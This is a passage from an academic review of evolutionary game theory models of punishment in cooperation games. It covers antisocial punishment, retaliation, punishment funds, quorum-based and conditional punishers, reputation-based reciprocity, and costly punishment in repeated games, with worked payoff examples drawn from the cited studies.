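If everyone starts as a punisher, cooperators who don't punish accumulate, as in the one-shot game, so punishment collapses first and then cooperation collapses too, even without antisocial punishers.

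The balance between mutation and fees that preserved some punishers in the five-player example does not exist here. With rare mutations and a large population, the punishers' share z would have to satisfy 10z² − 6z + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. Punishers therefore decline until they fall below 20 per cent, where defectors start to spread. Without antisocial punishers, the equation becomes 9z² − 6z + 1 = 0, and the balance exists only at z = 1/3. A small chance loss of punishers from that point is enough to start the collapse.

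Small groups can prevent this collapse, since groups with more contributors grow faster. When groups disperse after one generation, the sizes at which contributors win are as follows:

| Punishment available | Groups in which contributors win |
|---|---|
| None | fewer than 9 members |
| Only against contributors | fewer than 7 members |
| Only against defectors | fewer than 14 members |
| Both kinds | fewer than 9 members |

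Without punishment, cooperation wins only in groups of fewer than 9, because a contributor's own share of the benefit, 0.9/n in a group of n, must exceed the cost of 0.1. When only antisocial punishment is available, defection wins in groups of 7 or 8. When cooperators and defectors can both be punished, the effects of the two kinds of punishment cancel out if all types start equally common.

When groups stay together longer, punishers benefit more, because a group that begins with enough of them becomes fully cooperative and grows. In a large group whose other members are defectors, punishers must make up more than a third of the group. If the others are antisocial punishers, the payoffs imply that the punishers' share must exceed seven twelfths. Powers and colleagues give five twelfths, which is the share of antisocial punishers at that threshold. Fewer randomly formed groups reach the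 higher threshold, so cooperation prevails in a narrower range of group sizes. Antisocial punishment did not change this range when the fine was below 0.4.

### Retaliation against punishers

Some punishment of contributors may be revenge for earlier punishment, as the experiments suggested. *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (Wolff, 2012) examines when revenge benefits the player who takes it. Groups of three play a game that continues after each round with a fixed probability. Contributing costs a player 1 and gives each of the others 2. Players can then pay 0.5 to fine someone 1.5, and anyone who is fined can retaliate at the same price.

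There are four strategies:

- Conditional cooperators contribute first and continue as long as at least one other player did so in the previous round.
- Punishers do the same but also fine defectors until someone retaliates, after which they stop punishing.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone fines them, and then behave like conditional cooperators.
- Retaliators always defect and always hit back.

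A retaliator in a group with two punishers loses 4 in the first round, 3 in fines and 1 in retaliating. The punishers then stop punishing it and keep contributing, so it saves the contribution cost of 1 in every round. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile if the game lasts more than four rounds on average (a chance of continuing above three quarters). Long relationships usually help cooperation, but here they also make it worthwhile to intimidate punishers.

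Punishers help start cooperation because they turn reluctant cooperators into contributors. With a continuation chance of 0.6, they can also keep out both kinds of defector, but mutation eventually undoes this. Cooperators who do not punish increase relative to those who do, as in the one-shot game, and retaliators enter when few punishers are left. If mutation is weak, the population cycles between short periods of cooperation and longer periods of defection.

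With a continuation chance of 0.8, retaliators prevent punishers from staying dominant. Without mutation, the population ends up half conditional cooperators and half defecting types, and players contribute 50 per cent of the time in the first round and 37.5 per cent in later rounds. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, a few punishers are always present, and contribution rates rise to 60.4 and 52.9 per cent. Punishment therefore raises cooperation only while mutation keeps replacing the punishers, and it cannot stabilise full cooperation.

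Wolff leaves unprovoked punishment of contributors out of his model because experiments designed to separate it from retaliation had found no sign of it. But these experiments took place in Western countries, and Wolff knew of none in the places with the most antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak argue that explicit retaliation cannot explain the antisocial punishment in those places. If they are right, Wolff's model covers only some antisocial punishment.

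### Funds for and against cooperation

Players can also carry out antisocial punishment through a common fund. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) extends Sigmund and colleagues' optional game so that players can support a fund that fines defectors, a fund that fines contributors, both or neither. If players cannot see which funds exist before they decide whether to contribute, adding the antisocial fund reduces cooperation by about 6 percentage points.

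If players can see the funds, antisocial funds no longer threaten cooperation. Some players support no fund but contribute whenever a fund against defectors exists. With groups of five, r = 3 and a cost of 0.7 for supporting a fund, these opportunists make up about 77 per cent of the population and the fund's supporters 23 per cent. About 73 per cent of groups have a fund, since one supporter is enough to create it. A player who defects and supports an antisocial fund saves the contribution of 1 but pays a fine of at least 1.5, so this strategy cannot invade.

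Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, reports that punishers can win even when everyone must take part, players meet at random and nobody sees the funds in advance. In groups of nine, contributors can pay 1 into a fund against defectors, and defectors can pay 1 into a fund against contributors. Each fund multiplies its money by ρ and spends it on fines. A fraction α of this money goes on fining players who made the same choice in the public goods game as the fund's supporters but did not pay into the fund.

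The four types start equally common. If ρ is small, punishment dies out. If ρ is large, antisocial punishers win when r is low, and punishers win when r is higher but still below 9. Below 9, contributing costs more than it returns to the contributor. The fraction α must be neither too small nor too close to 1.

As with the earlier funds that fine non-payers, drift cannot remove established punishers. With ρ = 5 and α = 0.5, a lone cooperator in a group with eight punishers saves 1 but pays 20 in fines. But antisocial punishers have the same protection, and universal defection without punishment is also stable, so the outcome depends on the population's starting mix.

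From an equal start, defectors earn more on average, because the fines on the two sides cancel and each defector saves 1 − r/9. Punishers can still win because each player's number of offspring is proportional to e raised to its payoff from a single game, so the few highest payoffs count heavily. Contributors are fined most in groups with few contributors, where payoffs are low anyway, while defectors are fined most in groups with many contributors, where they would otherwise do best. With r = 5 and the same fund settings, an antisocial punisher earns 0.44 more than a punisher on average, yet a punisher leaves about 36 per cent more offspring in the first generation. Rand and Nowak, and Hauser and colleagues, base reproduction on each strategy's average payoff, so punishers have no such advantage in their models.

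Salahshour also studied a version in which supporters get back any money the fund does not spend on fines. Punishment then evolves even if α = 0, meaning that those who fail to pay are not fined. When there is nobody to fine, each supporter who pays 1 gets ρ back, so at ρ = 5 supporting the fund is profitable in itself. This version solves the second-order problem by paying punishers, and it applies only to institutions that produce such a surplus.

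### The assumptions that decide the outcome

Whether punishers prevail despite antisocial punishment depends on four assumptions:

- Who can fine whom. When mutations are rare, punishers hold the optional game if non-participants can neither impose nor receive fines. If either is possible, defectors or non-participants can protect themselves as well as contributors can.
- What mutation supplies. When mutations are frequent, cooperation needs noticeably more players who fine defectors than players who fine contributors, by 10 percentage points in the five-player example. Equal numbers cancel out.
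- Whether refusing to punish has a cost when nobody defects. If it does not, cooperators replace punishers, with or without antisocial punishment. A fund that fines non-payers removes this weakness, but it protects antisocial punishers equally well.
- Where the population starts and how payoffs become offspring. Salahshour's punishers need a large initial share, and below r = 9 they also need reproduction to reward exceptionally high payoffs more than average ones.

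## Punishers that act only under set conditions

In the one-shot game, rare punishers cannot spread because each one pays to fine every defector in its group, even when defectors far outnumber it. A player that punished only where punishment was likely to work would avoid most of these fees. In repeated games, such a player can learn how each opponent behaves, but in a one-shot group it has to rely on signals, numbers or reputations. It usually has to pay to observe these, and other players can adapt to its rule.

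### Punishing only with a quorum

Anthropologists report that people in small societies seldom punish alone. They gossip first and then act together if most of the group approves. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, build this into a model of groups of 18 that stay together for 25 rounds on average. Contributing costs c and gives each member b/18. There are punishers and non-punishers, and the first round has three stages:

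- Signalling. Each punisher pays 1.5c to show that it is willing to punish.
- Contributing. A punisher contributes if at least τ other members have signalled, and otherwise defects. Non-punishers defect.
- Punishing. If there is a quorum, the punishers jointly take 1.5c from every defector. If there is not, nobody punishes.

Players do not signal in later rounds. Each of the 18 players contributes as long as the group punished the last defection, but has a 10 per cent chance of defecting anyway. Non-punishers therefore respond to punishment but not to threats.

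Punishers lose less payoff as more of them join in. With m punishers, each loses 1.5c/m² per defector. A punisher acting alone would lose 1.5c, whereas each of four loses about 0.09c, less than 0.4c in total. Boyd and colleagues find this plausible because a heavily outnumbered defector is unlikely to hurt anyone in return.

Suppose that c = 1, b = 4 and τ = 3, so a quorum takes four punishers. In a group with exactly four, each loses 1.5 by signaling and about 1.3 by punishing in the first round, then gains about 2.4 in each of the 24 rounds that follow. Being the fourth punisher therefore brings a net gain of about 54. In a group with fewer than four, a punisher loses the 1.5 and gains nothing in return. In a group with five or more, any one of them could stop punishing without affecting cooperation, and would gain up to about 4 by doing so.

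Being a punisher is therefore advantageous only in groups that have exactly the quorum. If groups form at random, a rare punisher is almost never grouped with three others, so punishers cannot invade. On the figures above, their share grows once it reaches about 4 per cent of the population and stops growing at about 40 per cent, where most groups have more punishers than they need. Universal punishment is unstable for the same reason. Although punishers are still a minority at 40 per cent, more than nine groups in ten have a quorum.

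People tend to live with relatives, so human groups do not form at random. Boyd and colleagues use a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for foraging groups. Each of a rare punisher's 17 companions then has about a 7 per cent chance of also being a punisher. The rare punisher finds exactly three others 8 per cent of the time, which gives an expected gain of about 4.6, well above the cost of the signal. For a quorum of five, the chance falls to 2 per cent and the expected gain to about 1.2, less than the cost of the signal. Boyd and colleagues likewise found that, with b = 4c, punishers invade from small numbers if τ is 1, 2 or 3, but not if it is higher. With b = 2c, they cannot invade at any τ. If the ratio of benefit to cost is somewhat higher, they can also invade when groups are as large as 72 or relatedness is lower.

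Second-order free riders do little harm here. Players who contribute whenever enough others have signalled, but never signal or punish, avoid the first-round fine and so replace the non-punishers. They do not replace the punishers, because a group that falls below the quorum loses all later cooperation. Boyd and colleagues found that the share of punishers hardly changes. Liars, who signal and then leave the punishing to others, are a greater threat, and only the payoff lost by signalling keeps them out. Reducing that loss would make it easier for punishers to invade, but the signal would no longer reliably show who will punish.

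Much of the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the total cost of punishing a defector falls as the number of punishers rises. Otherwise, punishers would have to be much more common before a mixture became stable. The second is that only contributors can organize, so defectors cannot form their own quorum against them.

### Sixty-five strategies and a visible fund

García and Traulsen remove this second restriction in their 2019 model of funds for and against cooperation. A strategy specifies which funds a player supports (neither, one, the other or both) and whether the player contributes in each of the four situations that can result. That makes 4 × 16 = 64 strategies, and staying out of the game is the 65th. The model includes all of them, even those whose players pay for a fund that will fine them.

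When players could see the funds in advance, opportunists, who contribute only if there is a fund against defectors, made up 77 per cent of the population. A short calculation explains this share. With r = 3 and a cost of 0.7 for supporting the fund, a supporter always has a fund in its group and earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of its four partners is a supporter, and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the two earn the same when

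2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3,

which gives x⁴ = 0.35 and x = 0.77. In general, x is the (n − 1)th root of the cost of support divided by r − 1. Everyone in the mixture earns 1.3, exactly what a population made up entirely of supporters would earn. What opportunists save by not paying, they lose in the 27 per cent of groups that have no fund.

Supporters spread easily from small numbers among opportunists, because a single supporter gets its whole group to contribute. They cannot invade players who defect whether or not there is a fund. But while no funds exist, opportunists behave like those defectors and can increase among them by drift. If a is the share of opportunists, a lone supporter earns 3a − 1.7 on average, so supporters can invade once opportunists exceed about 57 per cent. This indirect invasion helps cooperation instead of destroying it, and it works even if nobody can stay out of the game.

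No single mutant can invade the mixture. A player who contributes even without a fund gives their unit away in groups of opportunists, and one who defects despite a fund loses more in fines than they save by not contributing. Twelve pairs of strategies form mixtures of this kind, and in the simulations they replaced one another from time to time. The pairs differ only in what they would do in situations that do not arise, so this drift leaves cooperation intact, whereas drift undermines unconditional punishers.

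García and Traulsen also required two supporters for a fund. The share of supporters rose from 23 to 43 per cent, while the share of groups with a fund stayed close to 72 per cent. Supporters can still spread from small numbers among opportunists, without the help of relatives, because they pay nothing when the quorum fails. In the model of Boyd and colleagues, a rare punisher has already paid for its signal when the quorum fails.

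The mixture depends heavily on opportunists being able to see the funds at no cost. If players cannot see them, the mixture never forms, and the population cycles among cooperators, defectors, supporters and non-participants. The model also assumes that the funds always work as intended, without corruption.

### Following other punishers

In experiments, people punish more readily when others do. Huang, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation*, model this with followers, who contribute but fine defectors only if the group contains at least H unconditional punishers. Groups have five players and r = 3. Watching for punishers costs a follower 0.05 per game. Each player who punishes takes 1 from each defector, and the punishing players split a cost of 0.7 per defector.

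The effect of followers depends on how soon they join in. In a group with one punisher, one defector and three followers, the followers help if H is 1, so the defector loses 4 and each of the four punishing players loses 0.175. If H is 3, the followers do nothing, so the defector loses only 1 and the punisher loses the full 0.7.

Huang and colleagues calculated what percentage of starting mixtures lead to lasting cooperation in a very large population. It was 51.5 per cent without followers, 62.3 per cent with followers at H = 1, and 44.0 per cent with followers at H = 3. The fall at H = 3 is partly because adding a fourth strategy lowers the average starting share of unconditional punishers from a third to a quarter, and followers who almost never punish do not make up for the loss.

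In a finite population, cooperation lasts only until drift has removed the punishers. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 players with one mutation per thousand updates. With followers, the cooperative phase lasted longer than without them when H was 1, but hardly ever began when H was 3. The same contrast appeared on a grid where players interact with their neighbours. With r = 2, defectors vanished when H was 1. When H was 3, unconditional punishers ended with an average of 15 per cent of the grid, compared with 33 per cent without followers.

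Followers never take over the population. Once the defectors have gone, followers still pay 0.05 for watching, so cooperators and unconditional punishers replace them. They also don't make cooperation permanent, because with very rare mutations and strong selection, the population still ends up defecting all of the time. *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (2013) studies a graded version of the rule, in which a conditional punisher's fine and fee both rise in proportion to the number of other punishers in its group.

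### Fining a few defectors and excluding many

A punisher can also change the type of punishment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games*, study switchers, contributors who fine defectors when the group has fewer than T of them and shut them out of the shared pot when it has T or more. They compare this to an environmental agency that fines polluting firms when there are few and closes them down when there are many. In their example, groups have five players and r = 3. The fee, the fine and the cost of excluding a defector are all 0.4, and each switcher also pays 0.1 to count the defectors.

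Exclusion lets rare switchers invade a population of defectors for any T from 0 to 4. A lone switcher grouped with four defectors excludes them all and keeps the whole return on its own unit. It earns 3 − 1 − 1.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, while defectors elsewhere earn 0. If T is 5, switchers always fine defectors instead, and can spread among them only if they make up more than about 66 per cent of the population. The advantage of exclusion depends on an assumption that Hauert and colleagues criticized in Fowler's model, that one contributor can produce the public good alone.

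Switchers cannot resist cooperators, who save the cost of counting. The threshold determines what follows:

| Threshold T | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 (always fine) | Everyone defects |
| 4 | Defectors and switchers can coexist without cooperators |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Cooperators, defectors and switchers coexist |
| 0 (always exclude) | The three strategies rise and fall in turn |

When T is 0, excluders replace defectors, cooperators replace excluders, and defectors replace cooperators. The three strategies would earn the same at about 75 per cent cooperators, 20 per cent defectors and 4 per cent excluders, but the population moves away from this point after any disturbance. Liu and colleagues attribute the cycle to the cost of counting. Without that cost, cooperators and excluders can coexist, as Sasaki and Uchida had found in 2013.

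Lower thresholds generally helped cooperation, but switchers did not take over. Defectors were the most common type for every T of 2 or more, and cooperators did better than defectors only at T = 1. Results were similar when switchers contributed a fixed amount to an institution that did the fining and excluding. In that case, all three types coexisted for every T from 1 to 4, and cooperators did better than defectors at T = 2 as well.

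The mixtures at intermediate thresholds need some caution because the payoff formulas count defectors only among a player's partners. In a group with exactly T defectors, each defector has T − 1 defecting partners and pays a fine, while everyone else has T and earns as much as if the defectors had been excluded. If the formulas counted every defector in the group, a threshold of 1 would mean excluding whenever anyone defects, which is the same as a threshold of 0 and should produce the cycle.

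### Harsher where people cooperate, or where they defect

*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) tests whether punishers should be stricter when most people cooperate or when most defect. It uses the kind of grid that Helbing and colleagues used, with equal starting numbers of cooperators, defectors, ordinary punishers and responsive punishers. Under one rule, responsive punishers double both the fine and the fee in groups where at least three of the five members contribute, and under the other, they do so in groups where fewer than three contribute.

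With r = 2.5 and a fee of 0.4, defectors stopped dominating the grid at a fine of about 0.46 under the first rule and 0.54 under the second. Under the first rule, responsive punishers rose from almost nothing to about 80 per cent of the population just above a fine of 0.46. Under the second, ordinary punishers defeated the defectors and responsive punishers nearly died out.

The difference comes from the costs. A punisher surrounded by four defectors pays 1.6 in fees under the first rule and 3.2 under the second, and is unlikely to convert anyone. Three responsive punishers facing two defectors also pay 1.6 each under the first rule, but each defector loses 2.76. Patches of punishers therefore spend most at their borders, where defectors are about to switch, and each new contributor gives neighbouring groups a majority too.

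Lee and colleagues describe the result as a saving of about 15 per cent, but that figure compares the basic fines. In the groups where the first rule takes effect, the fine is 0.92 and the fee is 0.8, so a lower basic fine does not by itself show that punishers spend less in total. On this grid, the advantage comes from where punishers are strict.

Real enforcement often tightens as defection spreads. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025) model this for two-player games. The strength of punishment, β, is between 0 and 1. It rises while the number of defectors exceeds θ times the number of cooperators, and falls otherwise. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T reduced by the fraction β, and the cooperator gets S plus a share η of the amount deducted.

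With T = 2, S = −0.6 and θ = 1, the game without punishment is a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome depends on η:

| Share of the defector's loss that goes to the cooperator (η) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | Everyone defects, with punishment at full strength |
| between 0.3 and 0.6 | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall in turn |
| above 0.6 | Half of the population cooperates, with punishment at a constant strength |

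Full punishment has no effect in the first case because it only reduces the gain from exploiting cooperators, and none are left. In the middle range, punishment brings cooperation back, then weakens as cooperators become the majority, and defection returns. When η is high enough, these swings die out. At η = 0.8, for instance, punishment settles at a strength of 4/9.

The share of cooperators in the stable mixture is 1/(1 + θ) and does not depend on the payoffs. It is 50 per cent if θ is 1. If θ is a quarter, enforcement keeps getting stricter until 80 per cent of the population cooperate. Full cooperation is never stable in a prisoner's dilemma under this rule, because punishment disappears when everyone cooperates.

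Ke and colleagues also found cases in which the starting point decides the outcome, but none in the prisoner's dilemma. In one, with T = 0.9, S = −0.6 and η = 0.2, exploiting a cooperator earns less than cooperating with it, so full cooperation is stable even without punishment. Full defection is also stable. In another, with T = 2 and S = 0.6, a cooperator does better than a defector when its opponent defects. If punishment also hurts the cooperators it should protect (η = −0.4), either half the population ends up cooperating or none of it does.

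No player in this model gives up payoff to punish, and players cannot adopt or abandon punishment as a strategy. The results therefore describe what an adaptive institution would do once it exists. They do not show whether punishers could invade or whether second-order free riders would undermine them.

### Defectors that protect punishers

Sasaki and Uchida (2025), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, return to punishers who bear the cost themselves. Players meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, can pay c to give the other b. Everyone has a public reputation, which is either good or bad. A donor who follows Sasaki and Uchida's strategy, here called a reciprocator, acts on two rules:

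- If someone helped it in the previous round, it helps whomever it meets next, whatever that player's reputation.
- If nobody did, it helps a recipient with a good reputation and punishes one with a bad reputation, paying γ to take away β.

Players keep a good reputation only by doing exactly what a reciprocator would do. Defectors therefore always have a bad reputation. Cooperators, who help everyone, also get a bad reputation as soon as there are defectors, because they help players whom a reciprocator would punish. Without defectors, cooperators and reciprocators behave alike and earn the same.

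Consider a population with a share z of reciprocators, the rest being defectors. A reciprocator receives help from every reciprocator it meets, while a defector receives it only from those who got help themselves in the previous round. The others punish the defector. The average payoffs are

- for reciprocators, bz − c(2z − z²) − γ(1 − z)²;
- for defectors, bz² − βz(1 − z).

Subtracting one from the other shows that reciprocators earn more when

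−Bz² + Az − γ > 0, where A = b − 2c + β + 2γ and B = b − c + β + γ.

A stable mixture exists if A > 0 and A² > 4γB. The expression is then zero at two values of z. The lower is the share that reciprocators must exceed to spread, and the upper is their share in the stable mixture. With b = 3, c = 1, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, A is 3.5 and B is 4, so the two values are about 18 and 70 per cent. Reciprocators therefore cannot invade a population of defectors from small numbers, but if they start above about 18 per cent, they settle at about 70 per cent.

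Reciprocators cannot hold the whole population. Sasaki and Uchida stress the indirect route familiar from the one-shot game, in which the share of cooperators drifts upward until defectors can take over. But defectors can also invade directly. Every reciprocator has just received help and so helps everyone else, including a newcomer who gives nothing. The defector earns 3 and the others earn 2. Without cooperators, this direct invasion is much less harmful, because it stops when defectors reach about 30 per cent.

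Once defectors are in the mixture, they keep cooperators out. Reciprocators and defectors both earn about 1.13 there. A cooperator has a bad reputation, so others treat it exactly as they treat a defector, but it also loses 1 every time it is the donor. It therefore earns 0.13 and cannot drift upward. A player who punishes those with good reputations, or who follows any other rule, can at best tie with the defectors, and only if it never helps or punishes.

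A stricter strategy lacks this protection. Sasaki and Uchida compare reciprocators with players who help the good and punish the bad, whether or not they received help themselves. With the same payoffs, the stricter players need to make up only 12.5 per cent of the population to spread, and they eliminate the defectors completely. Cooperators can then drift in, and defectors eventually follow. Reciprocators' leniency after receiving help lets some defectors survive, and the defectors' presence gives cooperators a bad reputation.

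The mixture also survives if following the rules lowers a player's payoff, such as through the effort of remembering reputations. In the example, it survives a reduction of up to about 0.27 per round in the reciprocators' payoff. The stricter strategy cannot survive any such reduction, because cooperators do better than it as soon as the defectors have gone. A small reduction makes the mixture more secure, because it also applies to a mutant with some other conditional rule, which then does worse than the defectors.

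Punishment raises the average payoff. If reciprocators only refuse to help, they make up 50 per cent of the mixture and everyone earns 0.75, compared with 1.13 when they also punish. With b = 2, the mixture exists only with punishment, and then only just, with 50 per cent reciprocators and an average payoff of 0.125. Even with punishment, the average payoff is well below what players would earn if everyone helped, which is 2 each when b = 3.

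The protection also depends on reputations that are public and never wrong. Sasaki and Uchida leave out mistakes in judging others. Their norm requires a lot of information, since to judge a donor's behavior, an observer must know whether the donor had just received help. If observers disagreed, reciprocators would sometimes punish each other, and a good reputation would no longer reliably separate reciprocators from cooperators.

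## Costly punishment and withheld help in repeated games

A player can refuse to help a defector at their next meeting without giving up any payoff, so costly punishment is worthwhile in a repeated game only if it achieves something that refusal does not. In a group, a fine can target the defector alone, but between two players, so can a refusal to help.

### Three moves between two players

Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2009), in *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment*, added punishment to the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a third move. In each round, both players choose one of these at the same time:

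- Cooperate: pay c to give the other player b.
- Defect: gain d and make the other player lose e. If d and e are zero, defecting means doing nothing.
- Punish: pay α to make the other player lose β.

A player who punishes cannot help or defect in that round. After each round, the game continues with probability w.

Rand and colleagues considered all reactive strategies, which respond only to the other player's previous move. Such a strategy gives the probabilities of cooperating, defecting and punishing in the first round and after each of the other player's three possible moves. They then looked for Nash equilibria in which two players with the same strategy always cooperate unless one of them makes a mistake. Mistakes matter because without them nobody would ever have to carry out a threat, and a threat not worth carrying out would work as well as any other.

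Whether punishment can belong to such an equilibrium depends on whether it costs more than cooperating. Against a reactive player, a move has only two effects on the player who makes it: its immediate payoff, and the other player's next move. Cooperating costs c now and brings b in the next round if there is one, so it is worth wb − c. Punishing costs α now, and the best reply it could possibly bring is also b, so it is worth at most wb − α. If α is greater than c, punishing is always worse than cooperating, and a player would gain by cooperating wherever its strategy calls for punishment. The only cooperative equilibrium is then generous tit-for-tat, which never punishes. If α is no greater than c, there are infinitely many cooperative equilibria, and some of them answer defection with punishment. (The abstract by Rand and colleagues states the two cases the other way round, but the payoffs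 rule that out.)

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player has cooperated. After a defection, it still cooperates with probability f and otherwise defects. Take b = 3 and c = d = e = 1, the values in the simulations, and a game that continues indefinitely. A player who defects instead of cooperating gains 1 and avoids losing 1, so it is immediately 2 better off. In the next round, it can expect 3f − (1 − f) from the other player's move instead of 3, a loss of 4 − 4f. Defecting therefore brings no net gain as long as f is at most one half.

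Fines can support cooperation where refusing help cannot. With these payoffs, refusing help in return deters a defector only if the game continues with a probability of at least one half, while a fine of 4 that is sure to be imposed does so from a probability of two sevenths. Fines can support cooperative equilibria even when b is less than c, so that two players who always help each other are both worse off than if they had done nothing. Boyd and Richerson found the same effect in groups, where punishment can enforce pointless behavior.

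In these equilibria, however, punishing is a best reply only if it is worth as much as cooperating, so a fine has to lead the fined player to help in the next round. With a fee of 0.1, that player must cooperate about 78 per cent of the time and defect otherwise. Punishment can therefore be part of a cooperative equilibrium only if players usually cooperate after being fined.

### Why generous tit-for-tat wins

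Rand and colleagues also simulated 50 players who each played the repeated game against all the others. Players tended to copy those who earned more, but one in ten strategy changes introduced a completely random new strategy. The fine was 4, the fee was either 0.1 or 10, and each simulation ran for 20 million generations.

Cooperation was common at both fees. Punishment was rare at the high fee, as the equilibrium analysis predicts, but even at the low fee players answered defection with defection much more often than with punishment. This held for every set of values Rand and colleagues tried, although harsher fines made punishment somewhat more frequent. The option to punish did not produce cooperation when b was less than c, although equilibria that would support it exist.

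Much of this follows from the payoffs. Because random strategies keep arriving, players often face opponents whose next move they can barely influence. Defecting against such an opponent gains 1, whereas punishing loses 0.1 even at the low fee. A punisher could recover this loss if the punished player then cooperated, but players in the simulated populations usually responded to punishment by defecting.

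Forgiveness helps because players make mistakes. Two players who follow strict tit-for-tat answer a single accidental defection with a long series of retaliations, and over a long game they earn the average of the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, which is 1 here. Two generous players soon return to cooperation and earn close to 2. If they forgive too readily, defectors can exploit them. Even at f = ½, a player who always defects earns 2, as much as a cooperator would, and the generous player bears the whole loss. This makes the generous player's strategy an extreme case of the generous zero-determinant strategies, which fix a relation between the two players' payoffs. The strategies that did best in the simulations were stricter and seldom cooperated after a defection.

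Reputations seem to add few cases in which costly punishment is worthwhile. *Indirect Reciprocity Provides Only a Narrow Margin of Efficiency for Costly Punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares punishing with refusing to help among players who judge others by how they treat third parties. Refusing to help was usually more efficient. Sasaki and Uchida's reciprocators are an exception, since they earned more when they also punished.

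### When fined players start to contribute

Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, reached the opposite conclusion with a repeated public goods game. After each round, players can fine non-contributors. Contributing and punishing are separate traits, so a defector may also punish. A fined defector starts to contribute, and continues until it has lost as much by contributing as it lost in fines.

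Suppose that three players meet for ten rounds, the multiplier r is 2, the fee is 1 and the fine is 3. Each unit in the pot returns two thirds to every member, so contributing costs a player one third. A defector that loses 3 to a fine will therefore contribute for nine rounds. The total payoffs in a group with one punisher, one cooperator and one responsive defector are:

| | If the punisher never fines | If the punisher fines the defector |
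|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Cooperator | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Defector | 13.3 | 7.3 |

The punisher pays 1 and receives 6 from the nine extra contributions. In general, a fine is profitable to the player who imposes it if

fee < fine × b/c,

where b is what one contribution gives to each other member and c is what it costs the contributor after counting its own share. The cooperator still earns 1 more than the punisher, because it benefits equally and pays no fee. But the punisher has no reason to envy it, since withholding the fine would leave the punisher with 3.3.

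Roberts simulated ten islands of 3,000 players each, starting with only non-punishing defectors. Groups of three played 20 rounds, and one offspring in a hundred received a random new strategy. Without punishment, fewer than 1 per cent of players were cooperators. When punishment was possible but defectors did not respond to it, 1.25 per cent were cooperators and almost nobody punished. When defectors did respond, about 94 per cent of players came to contribute without needing to be fined, and 51 per cent punished.

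The profitability of a fine predicted these results well. The next table shows the punisher's return per unit spent on fees and the percentage of cooperators in the simulation. The fee is always 1.

| Multiplier r | Fine of 1 | Fine of 2 | Fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5; 0.1% | 1; 0.2% | 1.5; 96% |
| 1.5 | 1; 1% | 2; 93% | 3; 95% |
| 2 | 2; 81% | 4; 93% | 6; 94% |

In the top right cell, punishment benefits the punisher but not the group. When r is 1, the pot returns exactly what the members put in, so the group gains nothing from contributions and loses whatever it spends on punishment. Punishers still spread, because they receive a third of every unit that a fine extracts from someone else.

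Larger groups need a larger multiplier, r. If the fine is three times the fee, r must exceed a quarter of the group size, which is 2 in a group of eight and 5 in a group of 20. The game also needs several rounds. With a single round, 12 per cent of players were cooperators and 2 per cent punished, but with four rounds, 94 per cent were cooperators.

Punishers do not take over completely, because a second fine adds little once the first has made a defector contribute. Each player would prefer someone else to punish, but would rather punish than let the defector continue. Roberts calculates that punishment stops spreading when the share of punishers reaches 1 − 1/s, where s is the return on the fee. For s = 6, that share is five sixths, or 83 per cent, well above the simulated 51 per cent. His formula allows for only one other potential punisher. In a group of three there are two others, and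 the same reasoning then gives 59 per cent.

### Taking back one's own contribution

Punishers can also profit when defectors never change their behavior. In *Advantageous punishers in nature* (Liu and Guo, 2010), a contributor pays c to produce b. Everyone shares only part of b, and the contributor can reclaim the rest by paying a second cost proportional to the fraction of defectors. Liu and Guo compare this to lions that kill a buffalo and then must keep hyenas away from the meat.

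Suppose that b is 3, c is 1, the reclaimable part is 1.8, and the second cost is 0.5 when everyone else defects. A lone contributor who reclaims its part earns 0.3, while the defectors around it earn almost nothing. Such players spread from small numbers whenever the reclaimable part exceeds the sum of the two costs. If the reclaimable part were only 1.2, they would have to make up 60 per cent of the population before they could spread.

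Players who contribute but do not reclaim are nominally second-order free riders, but they do worse than players who reclaim as long as there are defectors. They can still spread by drift once the defectors have gone, and defectors then return. With rare mutations and strong selection, 98 per cent of the time a population of 100 consists of players who reclaim, and the other two types each make up the population 1 per cent of the time. As with the excluders in the previous section, this result depends on a single contributor being able to produce the good and keep it. Reclaiming is closer to defending property than to making others cooperate, so the result does not contradict Rand and colleagues.

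### What the fined player does next

Rand and colleagues disagree with Roberts because their models treat a player's reaction to a fine differently. Rand and colleagues let the reaction evolve, and players evolved to defect when fined. Roberts fixed it in advance, since mutation in his model cannot produce a defector that ignores fines or hits back. In his own simulation, punishment disappeared when defectors stopped responding to fines and nothing else changed.

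Roberts gives another explanation for the difference. He objects that Rand and colleagues make punishing an alternative to cooperating, and that they study pairs, where tit-for-tat already secures cooperation and a fine can only reduce payoffs. This explains why fines add little in a pair, but it does not show that they would work in a group whose members refuse to give in.

Suppose that some of Roberts's defectors ignore fines, and that a rare punisher fines every defection over 20 rounds. With r = 2 and the same fee and fine as before, the punisher gains 10 from each responsive defector, which it must fine twice, and loses 20 on each defector that ignores fines. The punisher therefore faces another threshold, because it comes out ahead only if more than two thirds of the defectors are responsive. Until someone punishes, the two kinds of defector behave alike and earn the same, so neutral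 drift determines their shares.

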